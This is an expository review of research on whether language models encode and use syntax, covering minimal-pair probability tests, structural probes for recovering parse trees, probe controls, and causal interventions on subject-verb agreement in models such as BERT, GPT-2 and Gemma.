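If two sentences express the same message, subtracting one's log probability from the other's removes the effect of the message and leaves a difference that depends on the error. This doesn't work if the sentences suggest different messages. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. "Thieve" and "chasten" also differ in meaning, which may explain why sentence probability scores low on that paradigm.

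Function words can cause the same problem. In one BLiMP paradigm, the model should prefer "Brett knew what many waiters find" to "Brett knew that many waiters find". White and Arase's seven models averaged 25% on such pairs with common words, but 96% on a matching paradigm where "that" is correct. A model that always favoured "that" would score 0% on the first paradigm and 100% on the second, so the high score is poor evidence that the models have learned the rule. Warstadt and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019.

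Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from their account and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using GPT-2 and Llama models.

The first prediction is that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rise and fall together. They did, but this only weakly supports the theory. The sentences share nearly all their words, so a model based only on word frequencies would show the same correlation.

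The second is that a larger difference in log-probability goes with a larger difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. This is a harder test, because people had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. The correlation appeared in both English and Chinese. It should also weaken when the sentences differ more in meaning, and it did in English but not clearly in Chinese.

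Probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not compared in minimal pairs. Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from five English collections and measured the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one (the area under the ROC curve). It never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for length and word frequency. Within minimal pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time.

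Critics such as Evelina Leivada and colleagues regard this overlap as a failure of the models. They argue that people can judge a single sentence without comparing it to another, so if probability reflected grammar, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues reply that a well-calibrated model should give a low probability to a grammatical sentence with an unlikely message. This is a good answer to the demand for a cut-off, but it doesn't show that the models have learned the grammar, because a model that had learned only word sequences would also produce overlapping probabilities.

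A model might also encode grammaticality separately from probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on a model's representations identify grammatical sentences better than sentence probability does, and that the probes' scores correlate only moderately with sentence probability. This is evidence that the representations contain separate information about grammaticality, although the probes may have learned some of the distinction from their labelled training examples.

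### Correcting for length and word frequency

Long sentences and sentences with rare words have low probabilities however acceptable they are. The best-known correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR(s) = [log P_model(s) − Σ log P_unigram(w)] ÷ number of words

SLOR measures how much more probable each word is under the model, on average, than the word's frequency alone would suggest. In the invented corpus about keys and cabinets, the bigram model gives "the cabinet is old" a surprisal of 2.58 bits and "the keys are here" 3.58 bits, so the second sentence is half as probable. But its words are also rarer, with a total unigram surprisal of 12.5 bits against 10.9. The SLOR values are (10.9 − 2.58) ÷ 4 = 2.08 and (12.5 − 3.58) ÷ 4 = 2.23, so the second sentence scores slightly higher.

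Correcting for word frequency doesn't always help. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) notes that Lau and colleagues had found SLOR the best predictor of human ratings, but SLOR performed badly with the models in the newer study. In Hu and colleagues' pooled test, SLOR and the plain average log-probability per word did better than the other scores. Both divide by sentence length, so much of the benefit may come from that.

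The correlation with human ratings also depends on the model. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews work in which a recurrent network's corrected scores correlated with human ratings at 0.53, while BERT and XLNet, another transformer that uses words on both sides, later reached 0.70 to 0.74. Even these higher correlations account for only about half of the variation in ratings. Some of that half may reflect meaning or sentence length rather than grammar, since *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) points out that both also affect acceptability.

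### Setting models against one another

A correlation with human ratings may not distinguish a good model from a crude one. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) compared two n-gram models, two recurrent networks and five transformers. They showed 100 native English speakers pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which they would be more likely to encounter. On random pairs from Reddit, the models usually favoured the same sentence. No model did significantly better than another, and even a model based on two-word frequencies predicted people's choices quite well.

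Golan and colleagues then searched for sentence pairs on which two models disagreed. On natural sentences chosen this way, GPT-2 and RoBERTa matched people's judgements best and the 2-gram model worst. The differences grew when a program created the sentences by replacing words one at a time to make two models disagree more. All ten people who saw one such pair chose "A buyer can own a genuine product also" over "One versed in circumference of highschool I rambled", but the 2-gram model gave the second sentence the higher probability.

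On these artificial pairs, both n-gram models and the simpler recurrent network scored far below 50%. When two models disagree about a pair, only one can match a person's choice, so a score below 50% means that people agreed with the other model more often. It doesn't mean that the lower-scoring model is worse than guessing in general.

GPT-2 was the best model overall, but it made bad mistakes. For example, it gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a much higher probability than "You can reach his stories on an instant", and all ten people disagreed. Across the experiment, no model predicted a person's choices as well as other people's choices did.

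The hardest test compared a natural sentence with an altered version that a model rated at least as probable. People systematically preferred the original, and every model scored below 50%. Some altered sentences were ungrammatical and others were just odd, so the failures don't all concern grammar. Participants judged how likely a sentence was, not whether it was well formed, and the sentences were only eight words long, which left little room for long-distance agreement. The nine models differed in training data as well as design, so their ranking can't establish that attention brought the transformers closer to people.

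## Recovering parse trees from a model's internal states

To choose "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", a model only has to connect the verb with "keys", which it could do without encoding how the rest of the sentence fits together. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for the structure of whole sentences in the representations of ELMo and BERT, and much of the later work uses or revises their method.

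### Trees and distances

A dependency tree is a diagram of a sentence in which every word except one hangs from another word, its head. The exception, the root, is usually the main verb. In "Keys to cabinets vanish", "keys" is the subject and hangs from "vanish", "to" hangs from "keys", and "cabinets" hangs from "to":

vanish – keys – to – cabinets

The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them in the tree. "Cabinets" and "vanish" are next to each other in the sentence but three links apart in the tree, while "keys" and "vanish" are one link apart. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". It contains the words "the store was out of food", but in the tree "store" is four links from "was" and "chef" is one. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree,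 because the linked words are those at distance 1.

### How the structural probe works

The researchers run sentences with known trees through the language model and record the vector h of each word at one layer. Such a vector has to encode many things besides syntax. The probe therefore learns a matrix B that picks out part of the vector, and measures the squared distance between two words after this projection:

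d²(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

In other words, it subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by B, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. Training adjusts B to bring these values close to the tree distances, by minimising

L = Σ (1/n²) × Σ |tree distance(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

The outer sum runs over the sentences and the inner one over all pairs of words in a sentence of n words. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences from dominating the total. The same matrix has to work for every sentence.

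Hewitt and Manning chose squared distances because they gave better results, and geometry may explain why. If every link in a tree has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras' theorem two words three links apart have a squared distance of 3.

To recover a tree for a new sentence, the researchers compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of true links that this tree contains. It ignores which word of a pair is the head and what the grammatical relation is. A second matrix, trained to predict how far each word lies below the root, can supply the direction of each link.

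Suppose a very small model gives the example sentence these vectors:

- keys: (0, 0, 2)
- to: (1, 0, 0)
- cabinets: (1, 1, 2)
- vanish: (0, −1, 2)

The third number only separates "to" from the words with more content. Suppose also that training has produced a B that keeps the first two numbers and drops the third. The difference between "keys" and "to" is (−1, 0, 2), with a squared length of 5. Multiplying it by B gives (−1, 0), with a squared length of 1.

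| Pair | Links apart in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| keys, vanish | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| keys, to | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| to, cabinets | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| keys, cabinets | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| to, vanish | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| cabinets, vanish | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Before the projection, "keys" is closer to "cabinets" than to "to", so the spanning tree would contain a wrong link. After the projection, the three pairs at distance 1 are the three true links, and the score is 100%. Linking each word to the next would wrongly join "cabinets" to "vanish" and score 67%. The squared distance between "cabinets" and "vanish" is still 5 instead of 3. The loss counts each pair in both orders, so this error of 2 adds 2 × 2 ÷ 4² = 0.25 to it. A perfect fit would need three dimensions, one for each link.

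### The first results

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on Wall Street Journal sentences with known parse trees. The table gives the best layer for each version of BERT.

| Source of the tree | Links recovered (%) | Root found (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
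| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

Almost half of all links join neighbouring words, so linking every word to the next scores nearly 50% without any knowledge of grammar. The untrained layer, which has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer but random weights, is a stricter baseline. Its trees mostly linked neighbours, with a few simple deviations. Training raised ELMo's score 17 points above that baseline. The trees also need few dimensions. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, but a B that kept more than 64 or 128 recovered no more links.

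The blog post tested BERT-large on four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. Some trees had mistakes that no ordinary parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb. But the subject and verb stayed close together, even when the verb had the wrong number. This suggests the probe wasn't just pairing singular nouns with singular verbs, though four sentences are only an illustration.

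Linguists also disagree about which tree is correct. In the widely used Universal Dependencies scheme, "cabinets" depends directly on "keys", and "to" depends on "cabinets". *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) compared this scheme in 13 languages with one that gives more weight to function words such as "to". Probes on multilingual BERT recovered the Universal Dependencies trees better in most languages, by about three points in layer 7. Ordinary parsers learned both schemes equally well, so the difference probably comes from BERT's representations. But the probes recovered much of either tree, and a high score for one scheme doesn't mean the model uses that scheme.

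Recovery also improves with more pre-training data. *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner, 2021) probed RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text. The score was about 56% after a million tokens, 61% after 10 million, 69% after 100 million, and between 71% and 77% after a billion. The billion-token models with the lowest and highest scores had nearly the same perplexity, so models that predict words about equally well can differ in how recoverable their trees are.

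### Has the probe learned to parse?

A probe may learn its task by memorising words, so Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in all contexts. For parts of speech, the label was one of the 45 real tags. For dependency links, the label attached the word to itself or to the first or last word of the sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can only predict them by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on these labels.

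The results below are for ELMo's first layer. The bilinear probe scores a possible link between two words by multiplying one word's vector by a matrix, then multiplying the result by the other word's vector.

| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Random task (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
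| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links, small neural network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the neural network gained 0.1 points of accuracy over the linear probe but lost most of the selectivity. A probe with low selectivity could have memorised its answers, though it may not have, so its high accuracy is hard to interpret. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first.

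Hewitt and Liang didn't test the structural probe, which is related to the bilinear probe but more restricted because its output has to behave like a distance. It recovered only 27% of links from ELMo's word vectors without context, fewer than we would expect if it could learn to parse from word identity alone. But those vectors contain no information about word order, so the untrained layer's 60% is a better estimate of what the probe can achieve with little help from pre-training.

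Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that probes should be weak. They define what a representation R encodes about a property T as their mutual information, the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the property T, and H(T | R) is the entropy that remains once the representation R is known. A probe's average surprisal at the correct labels can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T. If parts of speech have an entropy of 3 bits and a probe's average surprisal is 0.5 bits, the representation carries at least 2.5 bits about them. A better probe with a surprisal of 0.3 bits raises the bound to 2.7 bits. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can build,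 and the fact that a probe learned the task doesn't count against its result.

Measured by mutual information, BERT's vectors contain as much information about a sentence's parse as the sentence itself does. They can't contain more, because BERT computes them from the sentence, and they contain no less, because two different sentences practically never get identical vectors. The same is true of a network with random weights, so mutual information can't show what pre-training adds. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a definition of how easily information can be extracted.

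They also compared BERT with vectors that depend only on the word. For parts of speech, their estimates favoured BERT in only five of 11 languages. For naming the relation between two linked words, BERT did better in all 11, but gave at most 12% more information. Much of what probes recover in these tasks is evidently available from the words without context.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that a rich representation can still be distinguished from a probe that has learned the task in information-theoretic terms. They also proved that comparing against random labels and comparing against words alone lead to essentially the same choice of probe. The two sides therefore disagree more about how to describe the result than about how to run the experiment.

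*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes a less arbitrary way to choose a probe. It argues that to find out what a component of a network could extract, the probe should have exactly that component's form. The researchers built a probe in the form of an attention head and recovered most of the syntax tree from BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. This result is more informative than one from an arbitrary neural probe because a real attention head could compute the same thing from the same vectors, though they left open whether any head does.

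### Structure or word meaning?

In a sentence about a dog chasing a ball, a probe could guess the links between words from their meanings. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed most of these clues by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". The new words had regular English endings, and each sentence kept its original tree. They trained the probes on normal sentences and tested them on both the normal and the altered ones.

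One probe learns distances between words that produce the correct spanning tree. The share of links it recovered from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa was on average 15.4 percentage points lower when the words were invented. With BERT, the share was still 20.4 points higher than with ordinary word vectors and positions.

The structural probe's score was the correlation between its predicted distances and the true ones. The baseline always predicts the most common links for sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017 (77%). GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

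Probe scores on ordinary text therefore overstate how much structure a probe can recover without help from meaning. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because, as Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out, it may reflect a weakness of the probes, which were trained only on normal words. The model also receives invented words as unusual sequences of word pieces, which may disturb its representations in ways unrelated to meaning. A fairer test would also train the probes on invented words, but there were too few.

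### A review of 337 articles

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers that had appeared by July 2025. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Among the 56 that compared parts of the network, most found the strongest results in the middle layers, though usually not only there.

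The 85% is weaker evidence than it looks. It counts what each study concluded, whatever controls the study used, and Graichen and colleagues note that positive findings are more likely to be published. Across the whole review, 69% of the articles covered only English and 58% of the results came from BERT and its variants, so many of the successes are repeated observations of similar models in one language. Probes also succeeded about equally often on every kind of syntax, while models' accuracy on tests such as BLiMP varies widely across them.

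Probing studies of models like BERT fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov's critique appeared. Later studies have tended to address narrower questions than whether a model encodes syntax.

### Which links are hard to recover?

An average over all links can hide large differences between grammatical relations. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained structural probes on five models and scored each of 42 relations separately. Overall recovery ranged from 76% for the weakest model to 82% for BERT-base, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J reached 78%. GPT-J's best result came after only eight of its 28 layers, so the middle layers don't always give the best recovery.

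The probes did best on links inside set phrases and between a passive verb and its auxiliary, as in "was eaten". They did badly on links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". The frequency of a relation doesn't explain this, because links of the "burned because I forgot" type are about as common in the corpus as passive auxiliaries. For BERT-base, a regression on three other properties explained 74% of the variation between relations:

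share recovered ≈ 1.045 − 0.252 × average log distance − 0.082 × head diversity + 0.163 × spread of log distance

Distance means how far apart the two words are in the sentence. If the logarithms are natural, doubling every distance lowers the predicted share by 0.252 × 0.693, or about 17 percentage points. Spread has a positive effect mainly because, for a given average, a wider spread tends to come with more short links.

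Head diversity measures how varied the heads of a relation are, and treats words with similar meanings as partly the same:

diversity = −Σ p(x) × log₂ Σ z(x, y) × p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of links whose head is x, and z(x, y) is the similarity of x and y, from 0 to 1. Two equally frequent heads with a similarity of 0 give a diversity of 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.6, the diversity is −log₂(0.5 + 0.3), or 0.32 bits.

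The distance effect is consistent with a model learning many local links as fixed word sequences, but some long links are exceptions. Recovery hardly declined with distance for the link between "think" and "needs" in sentences like "I think he needs cookies". Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of diversity as a limit on abstraction, because an abstract relation should be the same whatever words fill it. The effect may instead come from a limit of the probe. A single matrix B has to fit all the heads of a relation, which could be harder when their vectors differ, even if the model treats them alike.

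They also probed the RoBERTa model that Sinha and colleagues had pre-trained on shuffled words, and recovered only 9.3% of the links. They take this as evidence that the trees can't come from co-occurrence alone, but the figure is so low that a technical problem may explain it better than the missing word order does. A random tree over 20 words has a 10% chance of containing any given link, so guessing would do about as well. The structural probe had recovered 27% from ELMo's context-free vectors, and Sinha and colleagues' own parse probe found the right head for 69% of words in their shuffled-word model.

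### Structure that standard trees leave out

A structural probe learns from one annotation scheme, but its distances can also reflect distinctions that the scheme doesn't make. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, used this to test an idea from Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, which holds that the grammar builds sentences in stages called phases. They compared 1,000 sets of questions like these:

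- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In each question, the standard tree puts the lower subject ("him" or "he") one link from its verb. If the probe's distance reflected only that tree, it would be the same in all three. But at most layers in all 13 models tested, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters, the distance was shorter in "he ate" than in "him eat", and longer in "him to eat" than in "him eat". The differences were typically 0.1 to 0.3, compared with average distances of about 2 to 3.

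The extra word "to" could explain why the distance between subject and verb is longer in "him to eat", but not why it is shorter in "he ate" than in "him eat", since the words are adjacent in both. Chen and Chin propose that a phase boundary separates subject and verb in both "him to eat" and "he ate", but that "he ate" also lies inside another phase, which draws the two words together. This requires the extra assumption that the shared phase matters more than the boundary. Phase theory doesn't cover distances between vectors, so the data support this assumption as much as they support the theory. Grammatical agreement is a simpler possible explanation, because only "he ate" has a nominative subject and a tensed verb.

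To rule out agreement as the explanation, they replaced the model's early representation of the first verb without changing any words, for example by putting the vector for "think" in place of the one for "expect". The theory predicts that this swap should bring the lower subject closer to its verb and move it away from "what", and that the reverse swap should do the opposite. All four changes were in the predicted direction in eight of the 13 models. Agreement and the presence of "to" can't account for these shifts, because neither changed. But the vector for "think" may also encode that a clause like "he ate" is likely to follow, and a model could learn that from the words that usually come after "think", without representing anything like a phase.

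## Whether the syntax found by probes is used

Probes can recover much of a sentence's parse tree from a transformer, but they don't show whether the transformer uses the tree to choose words. If it does, models whose trees are easier to recover might also do better on tests of grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, looked for this relationship in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5.

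For each model, they trained three probes on parsed Wall Street Journal sentences: Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a variant that rotates the vectors and rescales each dimension, and a probe that predicts the head of each word, so it also has to get the direction of each link right. They then ran the probes on the acceptable sentences in BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs, and compared the share of links recovered with the model's accuracy on the pairs.

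A model with generally better representations might score well on both measures for reasons unrelated to syntax. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that needs good representations but no grammar. It takes two words of the same part of speech and predicts how far apart they are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that don't change with context.

### No clear relationship across 32 models

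The basic regression has one predictor:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

The table gives the results for the full benchmark. The p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least this far from zero if the two measures were unrelated. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Adjusted R² is the share of variation explained, with a penalty for each predictor, so it can be slightly below zero.

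| Probe | β₁ | p | Adjusted R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural, with rotation | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head of each word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the head probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

A model whose structural probe recovers 10 percentage points more links tends to be only 1.3 points more accurate, and this relationship explains about 5% of the variation between models. When the regression also includes the control score, the coefficient falls to 0.109. The only significant predictor in the table is one of the control probes.

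Agarwal and colleagues repeated the regressions for each of 13 grammatical phenomena and found a relationship only for anaphor agreement, the choice between "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The structural probe's score explained 27% of the variation in this case (p = 0.019 after correction for the number of phenomena), and its rotated variant explained 36%. They found no relationship for subject-verb agreement, where the coefficient was slightly negative, or for filler-gap dependencies, which link a question word to the position it would normally fill (in "I know what she saw", "what" is the object of "saw").

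They distrust this result because the control probe, which measures nothing syntactic, predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms just as well, with an adjusted R² of 0.299. With so many regressions, an isolated success may be a coincidence. That is a good reason for caution, but the control probe doesn't account for the effect. Its score didn't predict anaphor agreement, and including it in the regression left the structural probe's coefficient almost unchanged.

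Many links in a parse tree don't matter for a given choice, so Agarwal and colleagues also examined single links. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link connects "prints" to "aggravate". On four difficult sets of sentence pairs, they checked whether the probe found the critical link in the same cases where the model preferred the right sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60% of the time for most models. Unrelated outcomes would match 50% of the time if either the probe or the model succeeded in half the cases.

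The low match is weaker evidence than it looks. If a probe found the link in 90% of sentences and the model chose correctly in 50%, the two would match in at most 60%, even if the model needed the link every time it succeeded. Besides finding the subject, the model has to use its number and ignore the familiar sequence "vase aggravates". The probe also reads a sentence that already contains the plural verb "aggravate", whereas GPT-2 has to choose the verb from its representations of the words before it.

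### What a missing correlation shows

The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between probe score and accuracy. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the data are consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. Many of the models are different sizes of the same design, trained on similar text, so the effective sample is smaller than 32.

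Even a correlation of zero wouldn't show that any given model fails to use the syntax it encodes. Suppose all 32 models encoded the subject of every verb and used it equally, and differed only in vocabulary, such as whether they had learned that "loll" takes no object. Their BLiMP scores would vary for reasons unrelated to the trees, so the correlation would be near zero even though every model used syntax. Such a near-zero correlation is more likely when the models differ little in how well they encode syntax. Agarwal and colleagues note that accuracy varied too little for the head-word probe to predict it.

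A probe may also look for the information in a different form from the one the model uses. Its score depends on all the links in a sentence, while a model may need only the number of the subject. Probes also miss links more often when the words are far apart, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for links deep in the tree, so part of the difference between two models' scores may come from the probe. Models also need not represent grammar as a tree. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) averaged the vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and used the difference between the averages as a probe. In 25 models, this single direction separated the two kinds of sentence, even for many types of error missing from the examples used to compute it.

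A model may also hold several copies of the same information. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) points out that a probe can learn to read one copy while the model uses another. To address this, it hides a random part of the vector from the probe at each training step, so that the probe has to learn all the copies.

Agarwal and colleagues showed that a tree probe's score is a poor way to rank models by how well they handle grammar. But they didn't alter any representations, so their study can't establish whether the models use the syntax the probes found.

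### Removing a property

Experiments that alter representations are still rare. Graichen and colleagues found interventions in only 19% of studies. An early method was amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied to BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's final vectors. They then deleted the directions the classifier relied on. For a vector h and a direction d of length 1, deletion means

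h′ = h − (h · d) d

"Amnesic Probing" tested whether BERT uses a property such as part of speech when it predicts words. It trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's representations, then deleted the directions the classifier relied on. It repeated both steps until no linear classifier could predict the property, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, it deleted the same number of random directions.

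Probes detected whether a word began a phrase from BERT's final-layer vectors with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet deleting this information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy. So BERT encoded phrase boundaries in its final layer but didn't use them there, although earlier layers may have. Across six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and how much deletion reduced BERT's accuracy was only 0.085, but six properties are too few to support a firm conclusion.

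Deleting dependency labels, such as "subject" and "object", cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 7%. This is weak evidence that BERT uses the labels, because the procedure removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors, and removing 738 random directions cut accuracy to 12%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with gentler methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. One of them, mean projection, deletes a single direction for each label, found by comparing the average vector for that label with the average for all the others. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent after each deletion.

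| Property removed | Original method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency labels | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

In the repeat, deleting the first two properties with the original method lowered performance less than random deletion did, so the method gives no evidence that BERT uses them. With mean projection, deleting dependency labels lowered performance by about 15 points, while random deletion had almost no effect. This is decent evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles to predict words. It is limited because the words to predict were visible in the input, so the task was mostly to reproduce them. Also, a label such as "subject" doesn't identify which verb the subject belongs to.

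### Changing the number of a verb, step by step

A more precise kind of experiment changes one piece of information instead of deleting it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, did this with subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B, a small Google model.

1. **Find where the information travels.** They ran the model on pairs of sentences with a singular and a plural subject, such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager". While the model processed one sentence, they replaced the output of a single component with its output from the other. If this changed the preference for "has" over "have", the component mattered. At the last word before the verb, the largest effect came from one attention head in layer 13.
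2. **Find the form of the information.** The head's output varied mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other.
3. **Find what reads it.** A single neuron in the same layer responds to this direction. When its value is positive, it raises the scores of "are" and "were", and when it is negative, those of "is", "has" and "was".
4. **Change it.** They took the direction d from English sentences and added a multiple of it to the head's output while the model read Spanish ones:

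new output = old output + α × d

If the output lay at −3 along d for a singular subject and at +3 for a plural one, adding 6 × d would turn singular into plural and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. In the experiment, adding the direction made Gemma 2B switch to plural verbs after singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. In one example, the ten most likely next words before the change included "era", "es" and "fue" (forms of "was" and "is"). Afterward, "son" and "eran" ("are" and "were") replaced them, and most of the other words stayed in the top ten.

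Since nothing else had changed, the change along d must have caused the new verbs. The later layers of Gemma 2B therefore respond to this direction when setting a verb's number, and the direction works in both languages. However, a signal for "plural" contains much less information than a parse tree, and the experiment doesn't show how the model identified the subject or that it depends on this head alone.

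That last point matters, because a model can have more than one route to the same answer. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads in the smallest GPT-2 that typically attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences like "The woman by the window is", they forced these heads to attend only to "window". They then compared the probabilities of "amused", which suits the woman, and "dusty", which suits the window, using the score

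σ = (P − P_window) ÷ (P_woman − P_window)

P is the probability of "amused" when the choice is between the two words, and P_woman and P_window are its values after "The woman is" and "The window is". A score of 1 means the model treats the woman as the subject, and 0 means the window. The average over the test sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still favoured the true subject. This drop wasn't reliably larger than the one from redirecting four random heads, but the effect was reliably larger on a second measure, based on all possible next words.

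One explanation is that other parts of GPT-2 also carry information about the subject. If so, a failed intervention, like a missing correlation, doesn't rule out that the model uses this information, since it may be using another copy. The experiment does show that a head can follow a grammatical relation closely without being essential to the model's grammar.

### Shared mechanisms in newer work

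Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for grammatical information common to 23 languages in Llama 3 and Aya 23, both with 8 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few "features", each with its own direction. The same features often indicated number, gender or tense in different languages. Deleting these shared features reduced the accuracy of Llama 3's probes to 61%, near chance, but this only shows what the probes rely on.

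Brinkmann and colleagues tested the model itself by changing a single feature while Llama 3 translated a sentence. This often turned present into past or singular into plural, and rarely affected other grammatical properties. However, they had to push features well beyond their normal range, and the output sometimes became nonsense. They also found that some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the text Llama 3 produced.

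In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (August 2026) extended the work on agreement by comparing 29 languages. They swapped the outputs of attention heads in models from five families and found that the models relied on similar heads for languages whose verbs change with the subject. The heads used for English were more like these in the third person singular, where English verbs change too. But the prompts had the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", with the subject right before the verb, so the models hardly had to find the subject.

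Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, used harder sentences, such as "The men near the cabinet are". They trained a single direction so that swapping values along it between paired sentences changes the model's prediction. Directions trained on one language also worked in others, and worked better when the languages had similar syntax. The directions had much less effect on unrelated constructions, or on arbitrary continuations such as "dog" and "run".

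Because this procedure involves training, it can overfit, as a probe can. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found that the procedure's results on English filler-gap sentences varied considerably when they tested it with new vocabulary. Boguraev and colleagues ran a similar check with new continuations, and the transfer between languages mostly persisted.

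Kumon and Yanaka's main method swaps the outputs of components directly, without training. In Pythia 1B, the same few attention heads in the middle layers carried information about the question word in all seven filler-gap constructions they tested, including "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "It was the man that the boss scared". They found no such common mechanism for words like "any", which need a negation or something similar earlier in the sentence.

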